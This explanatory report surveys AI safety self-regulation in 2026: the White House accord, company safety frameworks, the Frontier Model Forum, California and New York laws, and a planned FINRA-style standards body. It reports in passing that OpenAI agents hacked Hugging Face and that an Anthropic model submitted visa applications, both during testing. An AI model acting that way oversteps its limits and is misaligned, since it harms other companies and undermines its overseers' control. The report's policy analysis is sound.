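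An independent committee of the board will review internal reports on how well the controls are working. Peach Bottom's board received INPO's history of the plant's failings only after the shutdown, so a routine for telling directors bad news earlier would be useful. The committee will still depend on what managers choose to put in the reports.

### "Morally binding"

Nobody announced any means of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Duball reports that he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC can pursue companies that deceive consumers, so it might have a case against a developer that publicly broke its word. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

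Supporters see the accord as a reasonable first step. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) writes that it charts a path towards a standard for self-regulation and is in many ways positive, though it leaves other questions unanswered. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety. The accord also had the advantage of speed. Congress was deadlocked, Trump opposed federal legislation, and the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said technological change had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete.

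Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, rejected the whole approach. He argued that the only way to reduce the harm is through "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race that pushes developers into unsafe decisions while the public suffers the consequences. The two-developer game supports his argument, since each developer is better off skipping the tests when there is no penalty for breaking a promise.

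"Only" may be too strong. Responsible Care had no serious sanctions either, yet its members had fewer accidents, probably because accidents hurt the members themselves. A developer whose agents break into other companies' computers also hurts itself. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, in which the plaintiffs argue that the company broke a Californian computer fraud law and that the agent's autonomy is no defence. If they win, developers will have a financial reason to keep the promise about hacking, though it will come from the courts rather than the accord. Developers have less reason to keep the promises on biological and chemical threats, because those harms would fall mainly on the public.

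The threat of regulation, which often makes industries keep such promises, was also weak in September. There was public demand for action, with 73 per cent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But President Trump, who would have had to sign any law, preferred self-policing and had close ties to the industry. According to The Straits Times, people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest individual donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports him. Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife together gave it $25 million.

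### What the signatories have done since

In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force's first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). It told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

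On 15 October 2026 the White House's AI task force adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including the control of models and who is accountable for them. Gold, in *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026), reports that the task force has 120 days to do its work, which would end in mid-February 2027.

The accord contained no dates. The task force and the six companies agreed on some dates when they met on 3 December, nine weeks after the signing. The table follows the list in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

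| Clause | What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for them in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal review | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent audits | Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
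| Board-level oversight | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | 31 January 2027 |

These steps are more precise than anything in the 2023 pledge. By February a journalist could ask each company for its auditor's name and the date of its committee's meeting, and would learn something even if the company refused to answer.

The substance is much less settled. Auditors need criteria, but the companies have until a month after hiring them to put their own internal standards in place. No date has been set for the auditors to finish, and none of the five steps includes publishing their findings. The controls are supposed to cover "critical areas", a White House phrase quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) that the full definition of these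 areas was still undecided.

As of early November, the administration had also not said how it would monitor the companies, and CAISSI, the obvious candidate to do it, had no permanent leader. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the December deadlines binding but says nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one.

### The King's ten principles

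A day after the Washington meeting, King Charles III held a reception at Buckingham Palace for another set of promises, the Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence. The King had brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, then ran confidential talks and drafted the text.

The ten principles are broader than the accord. They call for AI to serve people and the environment, for its benefits and burdens to be shared fairly, and for "prudence at the frontier", in the words of Ditchley (2026). Developers are to make models "safe, honest and transparent by design". Humans are to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

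They do not appear to add any duty that an outsider could check. Ditchley describes them as values and limits against which people might judge their choices, and says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. Its announcement mentions no deadlines, reports or inspections. The companies' status is also a little vague. LaCasse lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, while Ditchley speaks of participants who contributed.

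Commenting on the launch, John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, came closer to describing duties an auditor could check. He said engineers would have to put the principles into practice by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring the system as it changes, and being ready to intervene when something goes wrong.

The principles carry no penalties, but Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) suggests that critics could later cite them against the companies. That would matter most for Microsoft and Amazon, which took part in the King's initiative but have not signed the White House accord and so do not have to hire an auditor by the end of December.

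## Company safety frameworks and the Frontier Model Forum

The White House accord commits six companies to controlling their models but sets no level of danger at which they must stop. Some of those companies had already set such levels in their safety frameworks, which also specify the tests, the safeguards and who decides whether to go ahead. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers that break their own frameworks.

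### One threshold, from definition to decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that does AI research. Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost (within a factor of five), or if AI is improving, or Anthropic expects it to improve, at least twice as fast as it would without much help from AI. For this second condition, automation must also plausibly explain much of the difference, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

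Here, "twice as fast" means that developers make two normal years' progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year they use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which developers would have to achieve in one year for progress to double. Doubling the researchers' productivity might not be enough, because twice the effort does not always produce twice the progress.

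No single test can settle whether this has happened. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In July it narrowed the definition so that a steady pace no longer counts, even if AI is all that prevents a slowdown. In a document dated 9 November, it judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

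The policy pairs the threshold with two sets of safeguards. Under the first, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and search the logs for threats, test its models for dangerous tendencies, and fund ambitious security research. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished one item, an automated system for finding ways past its biological-weapons filters, on 6 October, almost three months early. The second set is more demanding, and Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry. A developer should be able to argue strongly that even a leading state could not steal its model, and that even its own chief executive could not misuse it. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone.

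The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If their case relies heavily on the danger that rivals' models pose anyway, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. The policy requires Anthropic to delay only if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon match its most capable model, or if it has strong evidence that all its closest rivals have contained the risk and it has not yet done so itself.

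*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic can end the pause whenever it likes unless one of the two conditions applies.

OpenAI's experience suggests that thresholds can change what a company does before release. On 7 August 2026 it determined that its model Astra might have reached "Critical", the top level for cyber capability in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in response the company began monitoring every use of Astra with software tools and moved the work to more isolated computers. It had also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant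 to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. The monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. These measures were burdensome, but the Hugging Face hack had just given OpenAI another reason to take them.

### Sixteen signatures in Seoul

Governments helped turn this practice into an industry norm. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Canada's Cohere, France's Mistral, China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and the United Arab Emirates' G42 and Technology Innovation Institute. Four more joined later.

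Each of the twenty companies promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, stating what level of risk it considered intolerable. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This was more than most of them had promised Biden. About a dozen had published a framework by around the deadline, and nobody had the power to punish the rest. Each company also chose its own thresholds, so the norm was to have a framework, regardless of its contents.

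### What the Frontier Model Forum can and cannot do

The companies also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced on 26 July 2023, five days after making their promises at the White House. The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023) says the Forum would draw on its members' expertise and support industry standards. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The members pay for the Forum, which also runs a fund for outside safety research. The fund began with more than $10 million from the founders and several philanthropists.

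Much of the Forum's published work consists of short technical briefs. One, from February 2025, covers how to set thresholds in safety frameworks, and another covers reporting on biological safety tests. Such briefs could give a newer company a starting point for its own framework, but members are free to ignore the advice.

In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share sensitive information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds: flaws in models, threats, and capabilities of concern. The flaws include jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a quick warning lets all of them fix it. A company gives away little by sharing a jailbreak, and it benefits when its rivals do the same.

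Sharing is voluntary, however, and the agreement is not public. The online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* expresses regret for having endorsed the Forum without being able to check how it would enforce the agreement, "if at all". The Forum has no equivalent of INPO's inspectors and cannot make a developer join, adopt a threshold or delay a release.

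### How companies rewrote their promises

OpenAI had once promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". In April 2025 it revised its framework, and Fortune (2025) reported that it would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) describes another clause in the revision, under which OpenAI might loosen its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

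OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it made the wider revision because safety depends increasingly on having the right real-world safeguards as models become more capable. Before loosening its requirements under the competitor clause, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce publicly that it was loosening them, and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version clearer and welcomed its attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but said the framework was not "much of a commitment" because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked.

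Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions in less than three years. Some early changes followed lapses in compliance. In 2024 the company found that it had finished one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. It had also failed to show that its tests left the required safety margin, and it replaced that requirement with a looser one. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves some credit for publishing them. However, a company that can amend its own rules can loosen any rule it misses, so it will seldom be in breach for long.

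The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic turned the strictest standards in its safety policy into recommendations for the industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

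Anthropic argues, much as in the two-developer game, that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the rewrite, acknowledges that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause, and argues that some old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. Anthropic also added requirements to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some cases, to let outsiders review the unredacted text.

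This is a good argument for binding every developer, but a weaker one for releasing Anthropic from its promise in advance. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Conditional promises can work when the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, but Anthropic's most cooperative clause requires strong evidence about every close competitor, so one secretive or careless developer is enough to make it irrelevant. OpenAI's clause likewise lets a careless rival influence OpenAI's safeguards.

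### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, publishes report cards on the leading developers. For the July 2026 edition, reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using an American school scale where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The table shows part of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with each company's overall grade from the winter 2025 edition for comparison.

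| Company | Overall (points) | Winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | D | F |
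| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not graded | F | D- | F |

The companies got their worst grades in existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. Mistral, xAI and Z.ai, which all signed in Seoul, got a D or worse for their safety frameworks. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

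The grades depend on the reviewers' judgement and the information available to them, which favours companies that disclose more. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model behaves. They are more useful for comparing companies, and differences in disclosure alone cannot easily explain the wide gap between Anthropic and Mistral.

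### California and New York write the norm into law

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill by the state senator Scott Wiener. Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener used its recommendations to write SB 53, a less strict transparency bill. Lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill further, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

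The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the most extensive duties on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year and publish any material change within 30 days. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

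New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amended version of March 2026 closely resembles California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Illinois has since passed a third law of this kind.

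| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can seek penalties | State attorney general | State attorney general |

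These penalties are small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer, earns about $1.4 million a day. California's maximum fine for one violation is less than that, and would not deter a company that expected to gain a week's lead by skipping a test. A lawsuit by the attorney general would also bring bad publicity and might alarm customers.

SB 53 has yet to produce a well-known fine, and its first big test exposed a gap in its reporting rules. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said that the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Most types of reportable incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The other type is a model deceptively getting around its developer's controls, but *California Charts the Frontier With First Law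 Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (Regulatory Oversight, 2025) notes that this counts only "outside of testing" and only if it significantly raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent could therefore break into another company's computers during a test without creating a duty to report, as long as it caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm.

In early December 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, backed a new bill that would slow AI development with what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls "speed limits".

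The federal government may block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump issued an executive order against them that relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband money, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress can override them. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that nobody has formally introduced, would block state laws on developing AI models for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

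### Whether the law rewards weak promises

Under *§ 22757.15* of the California Business and Professions Code (2026), a large developer is liable if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The state can therefore more easily fine a company that promises a month of testing before every release and once stops after three weeks than a company that promises only "appropriate" testing and spends two days on it. The first company's lawyers will probably advise it to promise less next time.

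*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the approach as a way to learn. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safeguards, makes them disclose the evidence and gives the state a chance to check it. Legislators can write better rules later. This is sensible when nobody knows which safeguards work, but it relies on companies describing their practices in enough detail to check. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

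Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposes instead that a federal agency turn the industry's best practices into minimum standards and hold every company to them. Companies could not then avoid the standards by making vague promises, but the agency would have to keep the standards up to date in a field where Anthropic rewrote its own policy five times in six months.

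It is too early to say whether SB 53 has made companies promise less. OpenAI added its clause about rivals before the law existed. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect, but blamed competition. How the companies organize their documents is a clearer sign of the law's effect. OpenAI (2026) wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its obligations in California and Europe, and keeps the internal practices that go beyond the law in its older framework. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents. If courts decide that the law covers only the compliance document, companies can keep their most ambitious promises in other documents that no attorney general can enforce.

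A required minimum can also make a company address a risk it has dropped from its own framework. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking manipulation in its framework and relied on its terms of service to deal with it. Harmful manipulation now appears in the contents list of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* because the EU's code of practice names it among the risks that developers must assess.

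## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a new organisation, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to write common standards for testing models. At present, a developer can rewrite its own safety framework at any time, and the Frontier Model Forum has no power to object. The three companies are basing the Authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine a broker or drive it out of business, and a federal agency supervises it. According to reports from September 2026, the new Authority would have no government supervisor, and nobody has said how it would punish a developer that broke its rules.

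### How FINRA regulates stockbrokers

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left American stock exchanges wide discretion to govern themselves under a new agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges and led to the National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" and hoped never to use it, according to an August 2026 article from the Cato Institute.

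Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control. The agency could now approve or review more of the private bodies' rules and disciplinary decisions, change those rules, and enforce federal law directly. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the dealers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It spends more than a billion dollars a year, most of it from the industry.

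The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Exploring the Dynamics of Regulatory Adjudication* lists FINRA among the few private bodies that write rules, enforce them and judge disputes. For example, if FINRA wants brokers to keep better records of what they tell customers, it drafts a rule and sends it to the SEC for approval. An approved rule binds every member with the force of law. FINRA's examiners check whether firms comply, and its hearing officers decide contested cases. A firm that loses can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

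Brokers accept all this because most cannot do business without belonging to FINRA. Expulsion can therefore put a firm out of the industry. In the two-developer game, a penalty that large would make testing the better choice even if inspectors caught only a small share of skipped tests.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), the most detailed case for copying the FINRA model, says the board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a member firm.

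### Lenient, and possibly too powerful

Critics accuse FINRA both of going easy on its members and of holding powers that no private body should have.

On the first charge, Fortune (2026) reports that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted" as a warning to investors, but did not apply the label to any firm in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting looked at public records of customer complaints, regulatory trouble and ties to expelled firms, and found at least 13 brokers that it thought qualified. SLCG is not disinterested, since it advises law firms that litigate over securities, but zero is still surprisingly low.

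FINRA also brought 14.4 per cent fewer new disciplinary actions in 2025, according to FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates*. The article relays the view of AscentAI, a compliance vendor, that FINRA is becoming friendlier to its members. Better behaviour by brokers could also explain the fall.

The second charge reached a federal appeals court in Washington in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*. FINRA was trying to expel Alpine, a broker, through an expedited procedure. In a preliminary ruling in 2024, the court concluded that FINRA probably could not do this before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Under the Constitution, Congress generally cannot give a private body coercive power without government supervision, and an expulsion might destroy a firm before any public official had reviewed the evidence. The ruling left FINRA's other powers in place. The Washington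 Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free markets, goes further and argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional.

An AI regulator built the same way would face the same challenge. If developers needed its certificate to release a model, a refusal could cost a company billions of dollars, and the company would probably sue. The Cato Institute article points out that closer government supervision, the obvious remedy, would bring back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. It proposes several small private bodies instead of one. A body for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. These bodies would write standards and run tests, but a federal agency would either decide whether to block a release or review a body's decision to block it before that decision took effect.

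That would reduce the constitutional problem, but a general-purpose model would then need to satisfy several bodies at once. Developers might also look for the most lenient body. The Cato article acknowledges this danger and proposes that the government's AI testing centre set a minimum that all of them must meet.

### Hassabis's proposal, step by step

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put the FINRA model at the centre of the AI debate with his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He argues that developers are racing each other and that AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. He wants the United States to set up a standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

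A new model would go through the following steps:

1. The standards body chooses a set of benchmarks. A model that reaches certain scores on them counts as "Frontier-class", and its developer becomes a "Frontier Lab".
2. The developer shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release. At first this is voluntary.
3. The body tests the model, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories where national security is involved. The tests cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk areas, and look for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.
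4. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical weakness that comes to light.
5. Once the tests have proved effective, passing them becomes a condition of releasing a frontier model in the United States.

The body would update its tests often, perhaps every three months at first, and replace any that had become too easy. It would write the first tests with developers. Later it would write "held-out" tests, which developers do not see in advance, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to give the right answers without making the model any safer.

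Frontier Labs would also be encouraged to publish technical details of their models, maintain strong cybersecurity, vet key staff and fund enough safety research. Start-ups and universities whose models fell below the benchmark thresholds would be exempt, but foreign and open-weight models that reached the thresholds would not be.

The body's most far-reaching power, which the essay mentions almost in passing, is that it could coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if the situation became serious enough. The essay does not explain who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, how long it would last or what would happen to a company that refused. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, highlighted this power when the proposal was first reported.

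Benchmarks measure what a model can do, so using them to define the frontier would bring a cheaply trained but dangerous model under the rules. But nobody knows a model's scores until it exists. Thomas would start with a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in California's SB 53. A developer can calculate its compute before training begins, although compute is a weaker measure of danger. Thomas would let the government agency, not the private body, replace the threshold with a capability test later, because the body's existing members would have an incentive to draw the line in their own favour. Under Hassabis's plan, the body itself sets the thresholds.

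A review before release would also come too late to prevent some of the harms that worry people most. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during testing, before any release that could have triggered a 30-day review. Thomas would therefore require safety tests for models that developers use only internally, and have examiners look at how companies choose data, train models and monitor them afterwards.

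### From a federal plan to a private one

The idea already had supporters when Hassabis published his essay. Thomas had proposed a supervised self-regulatory body in April 2026, and Google had adopted the FINRA structure in a policy paper in June. Hassabis told Axios he wanted the body to be running by the end of the year. The Washington Legal Foundation names Dave McCormick, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, among those who grew more receptive to the idea.

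The government also had reasons to want a more orderly process. After Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company switch it off. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. According to Thomas, neither the companies nor the government was satisfied with this way of working.

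Days after Hassabis's essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator, modelled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. The SEC knows more than any other agency about supervising private regulators, but it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

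A draft executive order for the federal plan then failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

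OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most other details come from unnamed people. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September, cites "people familiar with the matter" as saying that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body's name is tentative. The working group had considered several well-known figures for chief executive.

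Stan adds, drawing on later reports, that the Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. No charter, list of members or chief executive appears to have become public by early December.

Certifying auditors could be the Authority's most useful early job. The signatories of the White House accord are due to hire auditors by the end of December, but there is no agreed test of who is qualified. If the Authority does not open until 2027, the companies will already have chosen their auditors, and it would have to decide whether to certify firms that its own founders were paying. A refusal would embarrass the founders. Three of the accord's signatories, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia, are not among the three companies behind the plan.

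### What the Authority would lack

The table compares FINRA with Hassabis's proposal and with what the September reports describe.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Planned Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | SEC | Federal oversight, agency not named | None |
| Membership | Compulsory in practice | Voluntary review at first, compulsory later | Three founders, others not announced |
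| Rules | Binding once the SEC approves them | Tests that models must eventually pass | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors |
| Checks | Examines firms | Tests models before release | Certified outside auditors, other checks not announced |
| Penalties | Fines and expulsion | No US release for a model that fails | Not announced |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | Not specified | Not announced |
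| Board | Majority of public governors | Includes independent experts | Not announced |
| Funding | Mostly industry | Mostly industry | Not announced |

The Authority's founders may fill some of these gaps when they publish a charter. They could appoint an independent board or let the Authority fine its members under a contract, but they cannot give themselves a supervisor with legal powers or make a rival join. xAI or DeepSeek could stay out, skip the tests and win customers from the members. A member that disliked a ruling could also resign and keep selling its models, whereas a broker that resigned from FINRA would have to stop dealing with most customers.

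INPO's scores matter because an insurer and a federal regulator back them. For the Authority's judgements to carry similar weight, an outsider such as a large customer or a government purchasing office would have to insist on the Authority's approval.

A supervisor can also push a private regulator to keep writing rules. Thomas argues that a self-regulatory body left alone serves its own interests best by writing one set of rules that meets its legal obligations and then stopping. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the electric grid's private regulator to propose a standard on a particular problem, and the SEC can rewrite its private regulators' rules. Thomas would give the AI supervisor both powers and set a deadline, so that the government would write the rule itself if the private body failed to act. The planned Authority would face no such deadline. If its members preferred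 not to have a standard for models that improve themselves, for instance, nobody could make them write one.

Starting privately means the Authority does not have to wait for Congress. It also largely avoids the constitutional problem in the Alpine case, because a body that offers voluntary tests is not exercising the government's power. It could find out which tests work before anyone makes them compulsory, as Hassabis wanted. But under his plan, developers would know that compulsory testing was coming. Without that expectation, they have less reason to help design tests that their own models might fail.

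### Five questions about the design

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Duffy think a FINRA-style body could work but leave five questions for its designers to answer. Nguyen was chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute.

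One question is how the planned Standards Authority can stay independent of the companies that pay for it. Credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the firms they rated, lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. A majority of public governors helps, but those governors can develop conflicts of interest, and the board can then drift from the public's priorities even if the formal balance of seats stays the same.

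The authority would face a national security problem that FINRA has never had, because its test results could be valuable to an enemy. A test might show, for example, that a model can break into power grids. Early access to every company's models would also make the authority one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. It could leave dangerous capabilities unexamined if it had too little contact with intelligence agencies, but too much secrecy would turn it into an arm of those agencies.

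The body would also need legitimacy outside the industry. Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may not accept the verdict of a body that American companies fund. The public may not trust it if it tests for cyberattacks but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

Companies currently decide for each release whether to give outside evaluators access, and they require those evaluators to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Few people have the skills to run evaluations well, and most of them already work in the private sector.

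Finally, the tests may not be reliable. Models soon reach the top scores on a benchmark, testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate may be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model.

Nguyen and colleagues propose limiting AI companies' influence over safety standards mainly by dividing the work among separate organisations. One would define what counts as safe and adequately tested. It would take no money from AI companies, so they could not weaken the definition by threatening to withdraw funding. The companies would instead pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that builds AI benchmarks. Independent institutions would run the tests. One possible pairing is RAND, which has decades of experience with classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil rights.

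The plan does not specify who would pay for the standards. Government is the obvious candidate, but it already gives its own testing centre little money. Thomas suggests funding a private regulator with a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. No single developer would then have much influence over the budget. The money would still come from the AI industry, so the levy would not satisfy Nguyen and colleagues. Thomas would also keep standard-writing and testing in one organisation, with separate staffs. Testers learn quickly where a standard is failing, and they can tell its writers more easily if they work in the same place. The separate organisations in the plan for the Authority would need a reliable way to pass on the same lessons.

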